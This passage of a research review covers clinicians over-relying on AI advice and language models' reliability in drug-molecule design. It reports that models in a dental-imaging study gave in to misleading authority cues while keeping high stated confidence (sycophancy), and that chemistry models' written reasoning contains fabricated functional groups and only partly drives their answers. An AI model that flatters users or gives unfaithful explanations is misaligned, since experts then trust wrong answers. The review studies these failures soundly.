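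Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because the physicians corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than alone. But the physicians' behaviour depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
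| Kept a right first answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions. The 95% intervals are 17% to 53% for the first figure and 79% to 100% for the second, so the difference is very probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

The study shows an association between physicians' ratings of the citations and their abandoning right answers, but it doesn't establish that the citations caused them to do so. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who was already starting to accept that answer may have rated the citations more favorably as a result. Some questions may also have been confusing enough to make both a wrong answer and a weak citation look good. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so nobody knows how many of the 15 right answers lost in that cell would have been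 lost anyway.

Citations may have an effect of their own. Chanda and colleagues mention earlier research in which even random citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers. That research measured trust, not decisions, and its participants were not experts.

Relying on a citation that looks supportive is also sensible most of the time. When the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases with an apparently supportive citation and in 50 of 75 without one. Such a citation is misleading when the passage matches the topic of a question but doesn't answer it. For example, a passage stating that rosacea reddens the face would fit two of its subtypes equally well, but a physician choosing between them could easily mistake it for evidence for one of them.

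Chanda and colleagues suggest that future systems should require an explicit check before anyone revises an answer. Their procedure came close to this, because physicians had to judge every passage first. The physicians still gave up 15 of the 23 right answers when a passage seemed to support CORA. A stricter check might require them to judge whether the passage also rules out their own answer.

### Whether conversation adds to the risk

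The readers in Seoul and the dermatology physicians could not reply to the model. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI is short for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether replying makes people more or less careful. They gave 306 people ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy. They then saw a classifier's verdict, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

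One group saw only the verdict. A second could use a dashboard to explore explanations, such as which facts about the applicant had mattered most. A third got the same explanations through a scripted chat with buttons, and a fourth used a version of this chat that steered participants back to the reasons they had given for their own decision. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4 assistant, which chose a suitable explanation and discussed it.

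| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat using own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people less likely to keep their own right answers when the advice was wrong, and those who chatted with GPT-4 kept the fewest. Compared with the dashboard group, they kept far fewer right answers (0.11 against 0.29), accepted right corrections about as often (0.48 against 0.50), and took almost twice as long. The differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant.

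He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. This fits the finding that the GPT-4 group spent the most time discussing the classifier but understood it least of the groups that had explanations. When participants listed the facts that mattered most, this group's lists matched the facts the classifier actually relied on most significantly less well than the other groups' lists did.

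The experiment is better evidence against chatting with a language model than against conversation in general. RSR did not differ significantly between the scripted chat and the dashboard. It did differ significantly between the GPT-4 chat and the dashboard, but not between the GPT-4 chat and the scripted chats. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 chat as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Each participant had only about three chances to resist wrong advice, because there were ten applications and the classifier was right 70% of the time.

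The loan experiment also differs from a radiologist's consultation. Its task suited people without special training, and GPT-4 was explaining another system's verdict, which participants couldn't change by arguing. A language model that gives its own diagnosis can withdraw it after a good objection. This could make conversation safer than it was in the experiment, provided the model doesn't also withdraw correct diagnoses after bad objections.

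In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard, both of which explained the same heart disease classifier using the same methods. Five participants, ranging from students to practising clinicians and public health researchers, used both tools. The participants found the assistant easier to start with and clearer about which patient an explanation referred to. The dashboard let them see information about one patient and about the whole model at the same time. Neither tool was clearly better overall, and all three participants who gave interviews wanted a combination.

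The language model in this study's assistant chose which explanation to run and announced what it was about to do, but it never received the result, which appeared on screen in a fixed template. It therefore couldn't add persuasive commentary, whereas GPT-4 could in the loan experiment. This design may well reduce over-reliance, but it also prevents the model from discussing what the result means. Barbu and colleagues measured participants' accuracy on tasks and their ratings of each tool, but not whether they gave up right answers, and five participants would have been too few to settle that anyway.

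### How much expertise protects

Expertise should help a radiologist notice when an argument leaves out the right diagnosis. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, two neuroradiologists with 10 and 15 years' experience and three trainees with about three years' training diagnosed 127 brain tumours. They then saw three suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could revise their answers.

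| | Trainees | Neuroradiologists | Claude alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before advice | 48.0% | 69.3% | 50.4% |
| First diagnosis right, after advice | 58.8% | 71.3% | – |
| Right diagnosis in top three, before advice | 62.5% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Right diagnosis in top three, after advice | 81.1% | 90.2% | – |

The neuroradiologists were much better than Claude at putting the right tumour first, so copying its first suggestion would have lowered their accuracy by 19 points. With its advice, their accuracy rose by two points, or about five of their 254 readings, which could be chance. They used the advice mainly to fill out the rest of their list, where the gain was clear. The trainees improved on both measures, and their first diagnoses became more accurate than Claude's.

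These totals could still hide some harm. A rise of two points could mean that the neuroradiologists corrected five mistakes and lost no right answers, or that they corrected 25 and lost 20. A list of three also makes wrong advice less dangerous, because a reader can add the model's suggestion without deleting their own. Part of the trainees' gain may come from the structured radiology reports, which Claude received and the readers did not.

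*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) measured resistance to wrong advice more directly. Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read text reports of 15 invented breast cases, which GPT-4 Turbo had written and two radiologists had checked. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. For each case, half the residents saw a sensible estimate and half saw one that the researchers had made wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

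The ten residents in their first three years made the right decision about what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, 77.3% of the time with sensible estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. In the cancer cases, their right decisions fell from 23 of 25 to 12 of 25. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were right 90.7% of the time with sensible estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones. Their odds of following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of the junior residents' (odds ratio 0.09, 95% interval 0.03 to about 0.3).

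The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate. The advanced residents' median rating was 5 out of 5 for sensible estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so they could usually tell which was which. The junior residents' median rating fell only from 4 to 3. They seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but not enough knowledge to act on them.

The study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues probably makes expertise look more protective than it is. Every finding was already in the report, so an advanced resident could check the estimate against the text, and an error of at least 33 points is easy to spot. The synovial sarcoma suggestion in Seoul was a much subtler error. The study also had no group that worked without an estimate, so part of the 32-point gap among junior residents may be due to correct estimates helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them.

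Experiments with mammography software that is not a language model suggest that experts are more vulnerable to wrong advice when they have to find the abnormality themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Omissions can mislead too, as in a 2026 study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On cancers that the software had failed to mark, ten readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. The same readers became better at dismissing normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked. A language model could mislead a radiologist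 in a similar way if its list of diagnoses omits the right one.

### The cost of making experts more stubborn

Any measure that makes experts resist wrong advice may also make them resist right advice. The dermatology study allows a rough estimate of how many right answers are lost this way. Either the physician or CORA was right in 219 disagreements, and the physicians ended up right in 141 of them. They gave up 17 right answers but rejected CORA's right answer 61 times. If they had always switched to CORA's answer, they would have been right in 171.

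A rule against changing one's mind would have been far worse, because it would have preserved the 17 right answers but prevented 110 corrections. Nobody would know in advance that a system was right in most disagreements, and always deferring to it would remove the reason for having a physician. But the example shows why a safeguard needs to be tested on right advice as well as wrong advice.

### Answering first

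RT Medical recommends that radiologists record their own diagnosis before consulting a model, because this should preserve the confidence that protected readers in Seoul. The advice is plausible, but there is only weak evidence that it prevents over-reliance. All participants in the dermatology and loan experiments answered first, and many still gave up correct answers.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more direct comparison, again with mammography software. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations and secretly changed 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation first, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own assessment first, they changed a correct assessment to match a wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

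Those rates are almost the same, and the comparison may even make answering first look better than it is. The second rate is the number of right assessments that radiologists revised, divided by a total that includes readings where they were already wrong. If their first assessments were right about 86% of the time, as they were on the other examinations, the radiologists gave up nearly 40% of their right answers.

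Adding heatmaps roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But all six radiologists used the heatmaps in their last session, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Heatmaps are also a different kind of aid from a written rationale, and Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning protected radiologists from wrong diagnoses no better than an answer alone.

Recording a first answer is still worthwhile, because a department could then review the cases where someone abandoned a diagnosis that later proved right. The Milan researchers propose a similar way of teaching from disagreements.

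Stronger measures, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept advice. He and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which these functions reduced over-reliance. But a related measure, the chat that steered participants back to their own reasons, didn't help. Its users had an RSR of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary scripted chat and 0.29 for the dashboard. Reminding people of their reasons may not be enough if the next message explains the classifier's conflicting prediction.

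### Showing how sure the model is

If a model reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong, readers would know when to be careful. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Thomas Dratsch, who led the 2023 mammography study, suggests displaying the probability of each output. In the Seoul study, higher model confidence was associated with better use of the advice (odds ratio 3.82), though less so among experts. This too is only an association, and it may partly reflect that both the model and the readers were more likely to be right on easier cases.

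The suggestion works only if the stated confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right. A model that states 90% confidence in nearly everything gives the reader no useful warning and may make its errors more persuasive.

A misleading prompt can make this worse. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, an October 2026 study of dental imaging, gave models misleading cues attributed to an authority. The models' accuracy fell, but their stated confidence stayed high and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. So if a senior radiologist suggests a wrong diagnosis and the model agrees with 90% confidence, that figure may reflect little more than the radiologist's opinion.

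The Turkish residents also saw a percentage with every case, and the junior ones followed it even when it was badly wrong. The percentage was a risk of cancer, not the AI's confidence, but their behavior suggests that inexperienced readers don't automatically treat a probability as a reason to think harder. A fair test would give groups of radiologists the same diagnoses with calibrated confidence scores, uninformative scores or no scores, and measure RAIR and RSR in each group.

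### Warnings and training

Warning users that the model makes mistakes is the easiest safeguard to add, but it probably does little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial whose title states that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the reader decide which ones to reject.

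Training people about AI has had mixed results in reducing over-reliance. He et al. cite an experiment in which a tutorial that revealed a system's limitations reduced it. But Chanda et al. cite a study in which a language model's flawed suggestions lowered the accuracy of physicians trained in AI literacy. The ten-minute tutorial for the Munich residents taught them to write better prompts and wasn't designed to measure whether they could resist a wrong reply.

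Clinical training looks more promising. Both the Seoul and the Turkish studies linked greater expertise to better resistance to wrong advice, probably because experts know which alternatives a good argument has left out. Researchers can't randomly assign expertise, so some of the advantage may come from other differences, such as confidence in disagreeing with authority. A hospital also can't wait for its residents to become experts before letting them use a model, particularly since residents gain the most from right advice.

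It could, however, train residents on cases where a model gives a convincing argument for the wrong diagnosis. A resident would read the argument for synovial sarcoma, list other tumours that could look the same on the scan, and say which findings would tell them apart. Researchers could randomly assign residents to this training or to the same amount of ordinary teaching, then test both groups on new cases with both right and wrong advice. If the trained residents kept more of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, and didn't reject correct advice more often than the other group, the training would have taught them to judge advice rather than just distrust it.

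## How well language models reason about molecules

Radiologists who resisted a wrong diagnosis could often think of the right one because other doctors had already described that disease. A chemist considering a newly designed molecule has less to go on, since nobody has made it yet. How much the chemist should trust a model's suggestion therefore depends on how often such suggestions succeed and whether the reasons behind them are sound.

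### A molecule as a line of text

Chemists usually give a molecule to a language model as a SMILES string, a line of text that lists the atoms in the order reached by following the bonds. C stands for carbon, an equals sign for a double bond, parentheses for a side branch, and a pair of matching digits for two atoms that join to close a ring. Most hydrogen atoms are implied. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) gives the example C=CCC, a chain of four carbons with a double bond at one end. CCC=C is the same molecule written from the other end. A string can start at any atom and follow the bonds in different orders, as *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) explains, so a drug-sized molecule has a great many valid strings. Software can convert them all to one standard version, called the canonical string.

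When a molecule is written as a string of text, two atoms that share a bond may be far apart in the string, which makes rings and branches harder to follow than in a drawing. The string also doesn't give the three-dimensional shape the molecule takes inside a protein.

Software tools make up for some of this. RDKit, a free chemistry program, can calculate a molecule's weight, count its rings or check that a string describes a possible molecule. Other tools make predictions from past measurements. ADMET-AI estimates how the body would absorb and break down a molecule and whether it might be toxic, and Boltz-2 predicts how a molecule fits into a protein and how tightly it binds. Unlike a calculated weight, a predicted binding strength may be badly wrong. Yet most tests of molecular design use such predictions to decide whether a model has succeeded.

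### Reading structures and choosing compounds

OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes the newest test, MedChemBench, which the company released in November 2026. Its 99 problems come from 117 papers and patents, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* (2026). Each problem recreates a point in a real project where researchers had to interpret their results or choose a next step. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, compared with 58.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

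GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for assembling structures, but only about half the credit for choosing compounds and for predicting numerical properties. Its overall score was 84.5%, so those two weak areas can make up at most about a third of the total credit. The overall score therefore mostly reflects reading structures and explaining evidence.

Language models have improved at reading molecular structures. *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, describes a problem in which the model had to join a core and two side groups while preserving a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all ten, building a ring of 15 atoms instead.

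OpenAI graded the property predictions against published values, some measured in a laboratory and some computed. It acknowledges that the models may have seen those publications in training and that the scores don't show whether a model can find new drugs or improve laboratory decisions.

### Designs that another model judges

*SMDD-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 502 tasks involving 102 proteins. The models could use chemistry software but not the internet, and for each task they could run Boltz-2 at most eight times and ADMET-AI at most fifteen. The researchers removed the names of proteins and molecules to make it harder for models to recall published answers.

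| Task | Number of tasks | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | What decided success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a lead while holding other properties steady | 340 | 57.6% | 53.5% | Predictions |
| Build one molecule from fragments placed in a protein | 60 | 1.7% | 0.0% | Predictions |
| Replace the scaffold but keep the contacts with the protein | 52 | 3.8% | 3.8% | Predictions |
| Find features that separate active from inactive molecules | 25 | 12.0% | 28.0% | Measured activity |
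| Locate the main binding points in a protein | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Measured crystal structures |

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 40.2%, but 196 of its 202 successes were in lead optimisation. In those tasks, Boltz-2 and ADMET-AI supplied predictions to the model as it worked and were also used to score its final molecule. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are imperfect but treat their predictions as correct within the benchmark. A molecule could therefore pass because of a predictor's error, and the score would not distinguish it from a real success.

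The models also had trouble choosing among their own ideas. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had always submitted the best molecule it had written down, its success rate at replacing scaffolds would have risen from 3.8% to 32.7%. This estimate is generous because the model wrote down about 50 untested molecules per task, and some would pass by luck. But the result fits the low MedChemBench scores for choosing compounds. Han and colleagues also saw models repeatedly test variants of structures that had already failed.

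*MolDesignBench* (Jeong, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions that are more like a chemist's. Its 2,000 tasks each describe a project in words. A task has 7.6 requirements on average, and the model must infer many of them. A tenth of the tasks are impossible, and the model should say so. Success again depends on computed and predicted properties.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
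| New molecule, without tools | 11% | 4% |
| New molecule, with tools | 38% | 20% |
| Modified molecule, without tools | 17% | 17% |
| Modified molecule, with tools | 43% | 41% |

Tools helped a lot, partly because several of the 17 available could generate or modify molecules themselves. Without tools, GPT-5.4's new molecules met 75% of their requirements on average, but missing even one counts as failure.

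Claude Opus 4.6 recognised at most 2% of the impossible requests, so a chemist who made one would almost always have received a molecule anyway. Clearer instructions can help. When Jeong and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-235B every requirement as a number, it recognised 90% of the impossible requests for new molecules, up from 41%, and its overall success on new molecules rose from 19% to 35%.

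Both benchmarks tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* reports that three families of models are getting better at chemical tasks. The near-zero scores on spatial tasks may therefore already be out of date.

### Replaying real drug projects

In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine past projects, four from GSK, four from Sanofi and one from AstraZeneca. For each project, they showed the model a starting compound and four related compounds that had been measured, and held back the compounds that the company's chemists made later. The model proposed about five molecules in each of five rounds. It did this in two ways, by writing the molecules itself and by running REINVENT 4, an established design program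 that generates thousands of structures and learns to favour those with high scores.

Llompart and colleagues compared predicted values for the proposed molecules, which nobody made, with values the companies had measured in the laboratory for their own compounds.

In two GSK projects, the language model and REINVENT both met the goal of making the compound less fat-soluble. In a third, only REINVENT reached the target for membrane permeability, and in the fourth, neither reached the solubility target. In the Sanofi projects, both methods matched the later compounds on predicted activity, but proposals passed the project's threshold in only two of the four. The language model's molecules stayed closer to the known compounds, while REINVENT explored more widely and needed four to nine times as many operations.

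The solubility failure is weak evidence against the proposed molecules. The starting compound dissolved at 330 micromolar, and the target was about 1,300, which GSK's chemists had reached with one of their later compounds. But the predictor was trained only on compounds with solubilities up to about 200 micromolar, so it could not reliably identify molecules more soluble than the starting compound.

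The two successes both methods shared involved fattiness, the property the software predicted best. In tests on other compounds, the predictor accounted for 74% of the variation in fattiness, 48% in this kind of solubility and 41% in permeability. Llompart and colleagues conclude that predictor quality limited the results more than the design method did. That seems right, although they ran each method only once per project.

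Four chemists couldn't tell the model's proposed molecules from real compounds in a blinded comparison. The researchers had matched each pair for similarity, and twelve questions per chemist were too few to rule out a modest ability to tell them apart. A molecule can also look like a chemist's work and still fail in the laboratory. Based on five cases, the chemists judged the model's reasoning about structure and activity plausible but incomplete.

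### Predicting a value or recalling it

A model that gives an accurate property for a known molecule may have memorised it. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation across 22 models and 12 molecular datasets by checking the later digits of each answer. A good chemist can estimate a solubility roughly, but the third digit is usually within measurement error, so a model that repeatedly matches the published third digit has probably seen the published value.

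On one collection of measured energies for dissolving molecules in water, a model's median error was 0.020 kilocalories per mole. The collection assumes an uncertainty of 0.6 kilocalories per mole for most of its measurements. A real prediction could not match the measurements thirty times more closely than the measurements match the true energies.

Recall was concentrated in five of the 12 collections, including those on solubility, toxicity and boiling points. Allowing more reasoning increased the number of model–collection pairs with significant recall from 47 to 89 out of 264. In a further experiment, three of 12 pairs still showed recall after the researchers removed the molecules' names and replaced the characters in their strings.

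Removing names, as *SMDD-Bench* did, may therefore not be enough to prevent recall when the answer is a known value. Recall is less of a concern when the task is to design a new molecule. About 75% of the molecules that GPT-5.4 submitted for lead optimisation were absent from four large databases.

Recall also undermines explanations. If a model remembers that a compound dissolves well and then explains the solubility by the compound's polar groups, the explanation may be correct but isn't faithful, because it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

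### Whether the stated chemistry is true

There is little research on chemical rationales, and most of it concerns statements about structure. These are the easiest to check because software can compare a claim such as "this molecule contains an amide" with the molecule's structure.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, checked the reasoning of four open models on 12 tasks for fabricated functional groups. They counted a group as fabricated only if the model mentioned it in its reasoning and it was missing from the question, the model's answer and any reference answer. When asked to write the molecule that matched a description, one model, Chem-R, was exactly right 41% of the time, but its reasoning for about 31% of those right answers included at least one fabricated group. In one case, its reasoning mentioned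 nitrogen atoms, but the correct molecule it wrote had none.

Fabrications were about as common when Chem-R was wrong as when it was right. On a scale from 0 to 100, its average fabrication score was 6.8 for wrong answers and 6.4 for right ones. A chemist who caught a fabrication would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the answer was right.

Training can reduce fabrication. Li and colleagues trained Chem-R further, rewarding right answers only when the reasoning contained no fabricated groups. The share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of performance.

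In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by having them fill in a template of reasoning steps that software could check. GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether two strings described the same molecule 90.7% of the time, but all its checkable steps were valid only 23.3% of the time. This is a strict standard, since one miscounted ring fails the whole explanation. When models modified a molecule to improve it, their statements about which groups they had changed almost always matched the result, but the check that the scaffold had survived failed 73–83% of the time. This is a serious weakness in lead optimisation, where chemists usually want to keep the scaffold.

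### Whether the reasons produce the molecule

Li and colleagues also edited the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. They took 669 questions that Chem-R had answered correctly and replaced functional groups named in its reasoning with wrong ones. This made 5.1% of the answers wrong, compared with 41.3% when they made the same kind of change to the question. Across three models and two groups of tasks, edits to the reasoning had far less effect than edits to the question.

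The two imaging models in *Position, Not Provenance* followed most edits to their own reasoning. The comparison with Chem-R is rough, because those edits were designed to imply a different answer and Chem-R still had the original question to work from.

Chem-R's answers depended partly on its written reasoning. Replacing all of that reasoning with reasoning about another molecule made about 30% of right answers wrong. Part of the effect came from fragments of SMILES that the model had drafted. When Li and colleagues replaced these drafts with wrong structures, 11.4% of answers became wrong, twice as many as when they changed the names of functional groups. A chemist would probably skip the SMILES and read the sentences, which affected the answers less.

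The four models have only 8 to 24 billion parameters, and the edits tested claims about which groups a molecule contains. The results therefore provide little evidence about larger models, or about whether a model's argument for why a molecule should bind to its target affects the design it produces.

### The same molecule in a different string

The same molecule can be written as different SMILES strings, which allows a simple test of whether a model is reasoning about chemistry or about text. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which models matched each atom in one string to the same atom in another. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, now an old model, scored 69% when the strings started at different atoms but otherwise followed the standard rules, and 52% when the atom order was fully random. Strings that follow the same rules share long runs of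 characters, so a model can match many atoms without working out the structure.

*MolecularIQ* (2026) likewise found that unfamiliar versions of a string consistently lowered accuracy, as did renumbering the digits that mark ring closures. Both studies measured answers, and researchers have hardly examined whether a model's reasons also change when only the string does. A chemist can test this by submitting the canonical string and a rewritten one in separate conversations. If the model describes a chemical group as an advantage in one and a drawback in the other, neither explanation deserves much weight.

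### Why a convincing rationale is hard to check

Suppose a model recommends adding a fluorine atom because it will fill a small gap in the protein and strengthen binding. Software can confirm in seconds that the new molecule contains fluorine, but it is much harder to establish that the fluorine will strengthen binding, because structure is only a loose guide to activity. For each Sanofi project, Llompart and colleagues trained predictors on between 147 and 803 earlier compounds from that project. The predicted order of later compounds still matched the measured order only loosely, with a rank correlation of about 0.31 for renin, a blood-pressure target, and somewhat above 0.4 for the other three targets. Boltz-2 agreed with these predictors on only one of the four targets, so a chemist who checks a model's claim with a second tool may get another uncertain prediction.

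A rationale can also be right about one property and leave out another. One MedChemBench problem concerns compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research. A model could write a sound argument for compound 23 because it worked in cells at a lower concentration, or for compound 24 because it passed through cell barriers more easily and broke down more slowly in a test with liver enzymes.

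Guo and colleagues' results suggest that models handle such trade-offs badly. On average, models improved a single physical or chemical property in 83.5% of attempts but two at once in only 9.8%. For activity against biological targets, the figures were 45.2% and 6.1%. Success was again judged by predictions. The drop probably exaggerates the difficulty of meeting two goals at once. Guo and colleagues also report that models met each of the two goals about 71% of the time. They must therefore have met both at least 42% of the time, so the joint score seems to include some further condition.

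The decisive test is to make the compound and measure it, which Williams and colleagues estimate takes about two weeks at best. But a good result supports the recommendation more than the reason given for it. The fluorine might have helped by changing the molecule's shape or slowing its breakdown in cells. To test the stated reason, the chemist would need to measure binding with and without the fluorine, and ideally obtain a crystal structure showing where the atom sits. Few projects can do that for every suggestion, so a wrong explanation for a successful compound may guide the next round of designs.

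## What chemists gain from designing molecules with a model

Even if a model's predictions are often wrong, a chemist might still get useful ideas from it, or a quicker way to compare their own. Early systems mainly let chemists operate existing software in ordinary language. ChatChemTS, for example, lets them describe their goals for a molecule in a chat. ChemCrow connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, and its developers used it to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent, according to *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The developers of two newer systems, HALO and MolecularCanvas, started by asking chemists what goes wrong when they work with a model.

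### What chemists find difficult

Jeon and colleagues, who developed HALO, interviewed five medicinal chemists with 4 to 18 years of experience and watched them work. The chemists grouped molecules by which properties had improved, looked for fragments that recurred in each group, and combined fragments from different groups into a new molecule. They often pasted molecules into ChatGPT or Gemini and asked it to find the patterns.

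One chemist had to check hundreds of variants one by one. Another had to work out by hand which position on the scaffold each fragment occupied before looking for patterns. A third found that when they combined a change for solubility with one for potency, the model failed to preserve the parts of the scaffold it had to keep.

For *MolecularCanvas*, Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed four PhD students, a computational chemist from industry and the head of a drug discovery programme. Several knew exactly what they wanted to change but had trouble putting it into words. One had told a model to replace a ring they believed was toxic. If a molecule has three rings, the chemist must explain which one, perhaps by pointing to characters in a SMILES string or marking up a picture in another program. The prompt is harder to write when the chemist also wants to keep the core, lower the toxicity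 and make the molecule easier to synthesise.

Another participant said a model's suggestions need "extremely strong proof" because collaborators would otherwise be reluctant to synthesise them. Jeon and colleagues estimate that a compound costs about $2,500 to make and test, so this demand is reasonable. The explanation therefore has to convince collaborators who took no part in the conversation, as well as the chemist who did.

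### How HALO works

HALO follows the three stages the chemists described. In the first, the chemist supplies a starting molecule and the properties to improve. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in modifying molecules, proposes dozens of variants. Software discards those that have lost too much of the original structure, and prediction tools score the rest. HALO then groups these by which properties improved and which got worse.

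In the second stage, the chemist opens a group. Software identifies the core the molecules share and lists the fragments attached at each position, starting with the most common. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, uses this analysis and the predicted scores to summarise the group's strengths and weaknesses. It also suggests how to repair a property that got worse, specifying the position, the fragment to remove, the replacement and the reason for the change.

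In the third stage, the chemist combines suggestions from different groups. Clicking on a suggestion changes the molecule on screen and updates its predicted scores. The chemist can undo the change, edit the molecule by hand or save it as the starting point for another round.

HALO leaves the scaffold analysis to software, which is sensible given how often language models lose track of scaffolds. But Gemini's explanations still depend on the predictions. If the predictor wrongly treats a fragment as safe for the liver, that fragment will be common among the "improved" molecules, and Gemini will explain a pattern that doesn't exist in real livers.

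### One molecule, step by step

This invented example uses the four goals from one of the study's tasks. A chemist wants to raise PlogP, a score based on how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, and lower the predicted risks of liver injury, cancer and blocking hERG, a channel that helps keep the heartbeat regular. The starting molecule has a hydrogen atom at each of the two positions the chemist is willing to change.

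| Version | Position 1 | Position 2 | PlogP | Heart risk | Liver risk | Cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the first group | Hydroxyl | Hydrogen | Worse | Better | Better | Better |
| Typical of the second group | Hydrogen | Trifluoromethyl | Better | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Combined at the model's suggestion | Hydroxyl | Trifluoromethyl | Better | Better | Worse | Better |
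| Edited by hand | Hydroxyl | Chlorine | Better | Better | Better | Better |

The model explains that the hydroxyl group in the first group of molecules is polar, which lowers the heart risk but also lowers PlogP. It suggests borrowing the trifluoromethyl group from the second group of molecules, because it dissolves well in fat. The chemist clicks on the suggestion and sees that PlogP has recovered but the liver risk is now too high. They suspect a smaller fragment would be enough, try chlorine, and improve all four scores.

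The chemist now has a reason for each fragment that a colleague can follow. But every entry in the table is a prediction, and nobody used the software to predict how quickly the body would clear the new molecule. The body might clear it within minutes because of its hydroxyl group.

### Ten chemists with and without HALO's suggestions

Jeon and colleagues tested HALO with ten medicinal chemists who had 8 to 15 years' experience. Each spent 30 minutes improving one molecule with HALO and 30 minutes improving another with a simpler system, then submitted their best seven molecules from each session. The researchers balanced which system came first and which molecule went with each system. The simpler system had the same molecule generator, editor and live property scores, along with a language model to answer questions. It lacked HALO's groups, the explanations of those groups and the tools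 for combining suggestions.

| | Simpler system | HALO |
|---|---|---|
| Properties improved, out of four | 2.25 | 3.16 |
| Average similarity between a chemist's seven molecules | 58.3% | 46.1% |

The lower similarity means the chemists submitted more varied molecules with HALO. Both differences were significant (p = 0.0039). For the number of improved properties, a p-value that low with ten people means nine of them did better with HALO.

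The chemists also rated HALO significantly higher for spotting patterns, finding strategies and combining them, and for overall satisfaction. One compared combining fragments to playing with LEGO. Several found that HALO offered too many suggestions once they knew what they wanted to do.

The study is good evidence that HALO helps chemists raise predicted scores, but weaker evidence that its explanations contribute. A chemist could ignore the explanations, click through the suggestions and keep whichever gave the best score. The grouping alone might also have produced much of the gain. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the researchers would have had to give some chemists the same groups and suggestions without explanations.

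The scores also have problems. The quality measure counts how many properties improved, so a tiny predicted change counts as much as a large one. Both tasks also rewarded a higher PlogP, yet in three of the nine past company projects that Llompart and colleagues replayed, the main goal was to make the compound less soluble in fat. The HALO study could therefore reward a change that many real projects would try to avoid.

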